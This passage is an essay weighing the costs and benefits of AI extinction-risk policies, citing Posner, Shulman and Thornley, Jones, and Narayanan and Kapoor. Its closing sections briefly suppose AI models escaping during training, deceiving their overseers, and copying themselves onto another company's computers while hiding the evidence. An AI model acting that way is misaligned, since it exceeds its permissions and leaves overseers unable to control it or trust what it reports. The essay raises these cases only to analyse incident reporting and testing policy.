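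Estimates of the cost of human extinction depend as much on the value assigned to each life as on the number of lives. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal article about the fear that particle accelerators might destroy the Earth, examines the American judge Richard Posner's estimate of $600 trillion. Posner valued each life at $50,000 and doubled the total as a rough allowance for future people. At $13 million a life, his estimate would have been 260 times larger. The article calls his analysis fragile, which seems fair.

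### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, use this method to argue that the American government should spend much more on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. They estimate that a decade of precautions would cost less than $400 billion and reduce the chance of such a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average.

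They choose cautious values for the rest. At $7 million a life, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. The benefits might take ten years to arrive, so they discount the total by 7 per cent a year, which leaves $646 billion. If they count only Americans alive today, the figure falls to about $517 billion, still well above the cost.

The argument depends on the precautions reducing the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claim that the precautions would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. Nobody can check this estimate, though it sounds modest.

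Their total is also less about AI than it seems. At most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in costs they itemise is for AI. Nearly all the rest is for pandemics, including vaccines, protective equipment and a network to monitor waterways and wastewater for new germs. They show that the pandemic measures would be worth buying just to prevent another Covid, so an advocate of resilience could support most of this programme without believing anything about superintelligence.

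The chapter is partly a warning to other people who worry about extinction. Longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, often argue that extinction would prevent an enormous number of future lives. Shulman and Thornley say this argument "overshoots", because it would justify almost any sacrifice by people alive today for a tiny reduction in risk. A government that acted on it might cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies, and voters would vote it out. They think longtermists should instead persuade people to pay for refuges willingly. If each American were willing to give $5, that would provide $1.65 billion a year.

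The economist Charles Jones studied AI alone. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from Covid, when the United States gave up nearly 4 per cent of its national income in response to a disease that killed about 0.3 per cent of the people it infected. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than average annual output per head. If s is the share of income that a country should spend on reducing the risk, then:

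s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. Jones suggests at least 0.01 for effectiveness, 1 per cent for the risk, and 180 for the value of life, because an average American's remaining life is worth about 180 years of consumption. Multiplying the three gives about 1.8 per cent of national income.

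His full model gives much larger numbers. In the baseline case, the best amount to spend is 15.8 per cent of income each year for ten years. When he ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1 per cent, which for the United States is about $2.3 trillion a year. In 65 per cent of the runs it was best to spend at least 1 per cent, and in 33 per cent it was best to spend nothing, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it.

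Declining to guess is a reasonable response to figures this large, and Jones himself told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

The weakest part of the model is its assumption about how effectively spending reduces risk. In the baseline case, Jones assumes that spending a whole year's national income would remove half of the risk that money can remove, but he has no data to support this and doesn't say what the money would buy. He also assumes that companies will build advanced AI in any case, so a government can't use his results to decide whether to stop them.

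In slides for a later talk, Jones (2025) considered whether to develop AI if it brought rapid growth but also a one-time chance of killing everyone. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to people's welfare, they should accept up to a 33 per cent chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value faster, which he thinks is more realistic for people who already have plenty, the limit falls to 2 per cent or less. But it rises to about 25 per cent if AI would also halve death rates, because a death from cancer is as great a loss as a death caused by AI.

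Anyone proposing a halt has to address that last result. About 3 million Americans die each year. If AI would halve that number, a one-year delay would mean 1.5 million more deaths, and the halt would have to reduce the risk of extinction by about 1 in 230 to offset them. That is nearly 200 times the reduction needed to justify spending $100 billion. Most of the people who die in a year are old, so the required reduction would be smaller if we counted years of life instead of lives, and nobody has shown that AI will halve death rates. Still, the delay to cures could be the main harm of a long halt.

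### Policies that could backfire

In Jones's simulations, safety spending sometimes achieves nothing but never makes things worse, whereas real policies can do harm. For example, a halt that bound only careful companies might leave AI development to careless ones or push research into secret military laboratories.

Suppose the $100 billion policy lowers the risk of everyone dying by 0.1 percentage points if it works and raises it by the same amount if it backfires. If each life is valued at $13 million, a change of that size is worth $4.42 trillion to 340 million Americans. All these figures are illustrative.

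| Chance of backfiring | Average change in risk (percentage points) | Net value after paying $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.10 | +$4.32 trillion |
| 20% | −0.06 | +$2.55 trillion |
| 45% | −0.01 | +$0.34 trillion |
| 50% | 0 | −$0.10 trillion |
| 60% | +0.02 | −$0.98 trillion |

If the policy were free, it would be worth adopting as long as the chance of backfiring was below 50 per cent. That limit falls to 48.9 per cent if the policy costs $100 billion and to 47.7 per cent if it costs $200 billion. Doubling the cost therefore hardly matters, but a modest change in the estimated chance of backfiring can turn a huge expected gain into a huge expected loss.

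This is true only if the possible effect is large. If the policy could change the risk by only 1 in 30,000 either way, the limit would fall to about 16 per cent and the cost would matter a great deal. So a minister who thinks AI policy has little influence on extinction should examine the cost closely, and one who thinks it has a large influence should spend most of the time on whether the policy might do harm.

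Supporters of different framings disagree about which policies would make catastrophes less likely. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that non-proliferation could make them more likely, partly because only researchers at a few companies would have the access that safety research needs. They admit that the open models they prefer could also backfire, by making a superintelligent system harder to control.

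### What the sums leave out

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to using probabilities of extinction at all, and argue this most fully in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the cards. People forecasting extinction have neither past cases nor a precise model, and their estimates often differ by a factor of ten or more.

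The break-even formula avoids part of this problem because using it requires knowing only whether a policy lowers the risk by at least 1 in 44,000, whatever the risk is. But someone still has to judge the policy's effect, including whether it raises or lowers the risk. The objection also weakens the case against restrictions, because if nobody can estimate the chance of extinction, nobody can be confident that it is too small to worry about or that non-proliferation would raise it.

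Where there is doubt, Narayanan and Kapoor would favour liberty. They hold that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that nobody knows how to quantify the harm of violating this principle. The argument is stronger against licensing AI developers than against funding vaccines, since a vaccine programme costs taxpayers money but doesn't forbid anyone to do anything. People who fear losing control of AI can reply that such a loss would threaten liberty too.

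Restrictions on liberty can also reduce welfare in ways that nobody foresees. In a second essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute), Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the American government once restricted exports of encryption software because it might help criminals. Courts and later administrations rolled the restrictions back, and online banking and shopping came to depend on encryption. An official estimating the harm from the restrictions at the start could hardly have accounted for industries that didn't exist yet.

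Cost-benefit analysis also leaves out who bears the harm. Facial recognition might help a police force prevent ten murders a year but also lead it to jail 50 innocent people, most of them from one minority. If a life is valued at $13 million, the system passes a cost-benefit test unless each wrongful imprisonment costs more than $2.6 million. Many people would reject it anyway, because the same group is repeatedly harmed for everyone else's safety. European law reflects this view in places. An essay published by ESCP, a business school, notes that the European Union bans the uses of AI that it considers incompatible with fundamental rights.

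Some people who fear catastrophe reject cost-benefit analysis for the opposite reason. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) argues that ruin is permanent and therefore infinitely harmful. Any nonzero chance of it then outweighs every possible benefit, which makes cost-benefit analysis "no longer a useful paradigm". But a policy against AI might also slightly raise the chance of ruin, for instance by delaying a defence against an engineered plague. There are then infinite harms on both sides, and the argument gives no way to choose between them.

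### Policies with many supporters and policies with few

Some policies make sense under several framings, although supporters want different things from them. Others depend mainly on the existential-risk narrative.

| Policy | Existential-risk narrative | Present-harms framing | National-security framing | Resilience framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Early signs of lost control | Evidence for victims and courts | Warning of attacks | Lessons for defenders |
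| Outside testing | Finds dangerous abilities | Finds bias and unsafe products | Finds skill at hacking or weapons | Finds weaknesses to repair |
| Cyber defence | Fewer systems for AI to take over | Less fraud and data theft | Protection from hostile states | A central aim |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Reveals hidden dangers | Reveals abuses | Useful, but in tension with secrecy | Reveals flaws |
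| A halt to advanced development | A central aim for some | Little direct reason | Opposed unless rivals stop too | Opposed |
| A global cap on computing power | Makes a halt easier to check | Might save energy | Opposed unless it binds rivals | Opposed |

The four policies at the top are cheap compared with the sums above and unlikely to increase the risk of extinction. Kapoor and Narayanan's second essay helps explain why these policies arouse less opposition. They call a government measure more "extraordinary" the more it restricts people because of harms that haven't happened, burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. A law that makes companies report real incidents does none of these things.

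A halt passed by Congress would plainly do the first and not the third. The second is harder to judge. Kapoor and Narayanan are thinking of criminals who misuse a model, and in that case restricting the company punishes someone other than the criminal. But if a company loses control of its own system, the company is responsible. A halt would still burden developers whose models had caused no harm, and patients waiting for new drugs.

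A global cap would limit how much computing power anyone could use to train a model. Governments would have to inspect data centres, track chips around the world, and lower the cap as better methods let developers build more capable models with less computing power. The cap would need the participation of the United States and China above all. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) found no public preference for international rules over national ones in those two countries, unlike in the other five it covered.

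People who support a halt don't necessarily care more about future generations than everyone else does. By the break-even formula, someone who believed that a halt would cut the chance of extinction by one percentage point would value the halt at $44 trillion for Americans alone, which is more than the United States produces in a year. The formula becomes unreliable at that scale, because people can't pay more than they have. Even so, most of the disagreement about a halt seems to be about facts: how likely extinction is, whether a halt would prevent it, and what the halt would delay.

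### Whether agreement on policy makes the framing unimportant

Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* is the best evidence that the framing hardly matters. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote this November 2025 essay with three people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI quickly becomes superintelligent. The two sides disagree about nearly everything else. Some of them had spent two days at a workshop that July looking for strong disagreements about the next few years, and were surprised to find none. They agreed on independent audits, openness about safety measures, protection for whistleblowers and more expertise in government. They also agreed that nobody should let AI control critical systems, and that a secret burst of rapid AI progress would be dangerous.

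Shulman and Thornley make a related argument that a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one based on concern for future generations, because the most effective measures pass both tests and later ones add less and less. This is persuasive for pandemics, but for AI it assumes that research and better governance are among the most effective measures. MIRI thinks that only a worldwide halt would work. If MIRI is right, a government could adopt every measure that passes both tests and still leave most of the danger in place.

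The joint essay has the same gap. *AI 2027* accepts that outside controls can contain weaker systems, but expects them to fail as AI becomes superhuman. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the controls to keep helping. So the agreement covers what to do while AI is still controllable.

Even when people agree on a policy, the way they frame AI risk affects how the law is written, so supporters of incident reporting could all be disappointed by the result. The law must define an incident. Someone worried about loss of control would include an escape during training that hurt nobody, which California's SB 53 leaves out. Someone worried about present harms would include a wrongful arrest. A security agency might want the reports kept secret, while a hospital could use them only if someone shared them.

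Work on present harms and work on existential risk also have to share a budget. A testing institute can assign staff to examine biased hiring software or models that deceive their overseers, but time spent on one leaves less for the other. Britain's AISI made such a choice when it stopped working on bias.

People can support the same measure for reasons that later divide them. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right, but because AI is not normal. On this view, the West must keep control of the technology and must not slow its defences while its adversaries improve their attacks. Someone who holds this view and an advocate of resilience might both vote for more cyber defence this year, then disagree over whether to share the resulting tools with other countries.

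Agreement hasn't been enough to get the shared policies adopted, either. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan complained that they had not yet seen concrete federal action even on measures that both camps supported, such as audits and protection for independent safety researchers. The September accord has since provided for outside audits, but it is voluntary. Kapoor and Narayanan suspect that governments find it easier to restrict a few AI companies than to coordinate the many agencies, hospitals and small businesses that would have to improve their defences.

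The framing matters most when a policy supported under both framings reveals a danger. Suppose an outside tester reports that a new model has copied itself to another company's computers and hidden the evidence. Under the resilience framing, the next step is to repair the weakness and tell other companies about it, whereas under the existential-risk narrative it may be to stop training. Narayanan and Kapoor say policymakers should be readier to change course if AI develops differently than they expect. A government could make that advice more useful by deciding before the test which results would lead it to restrict a model and who could lift the restriction.
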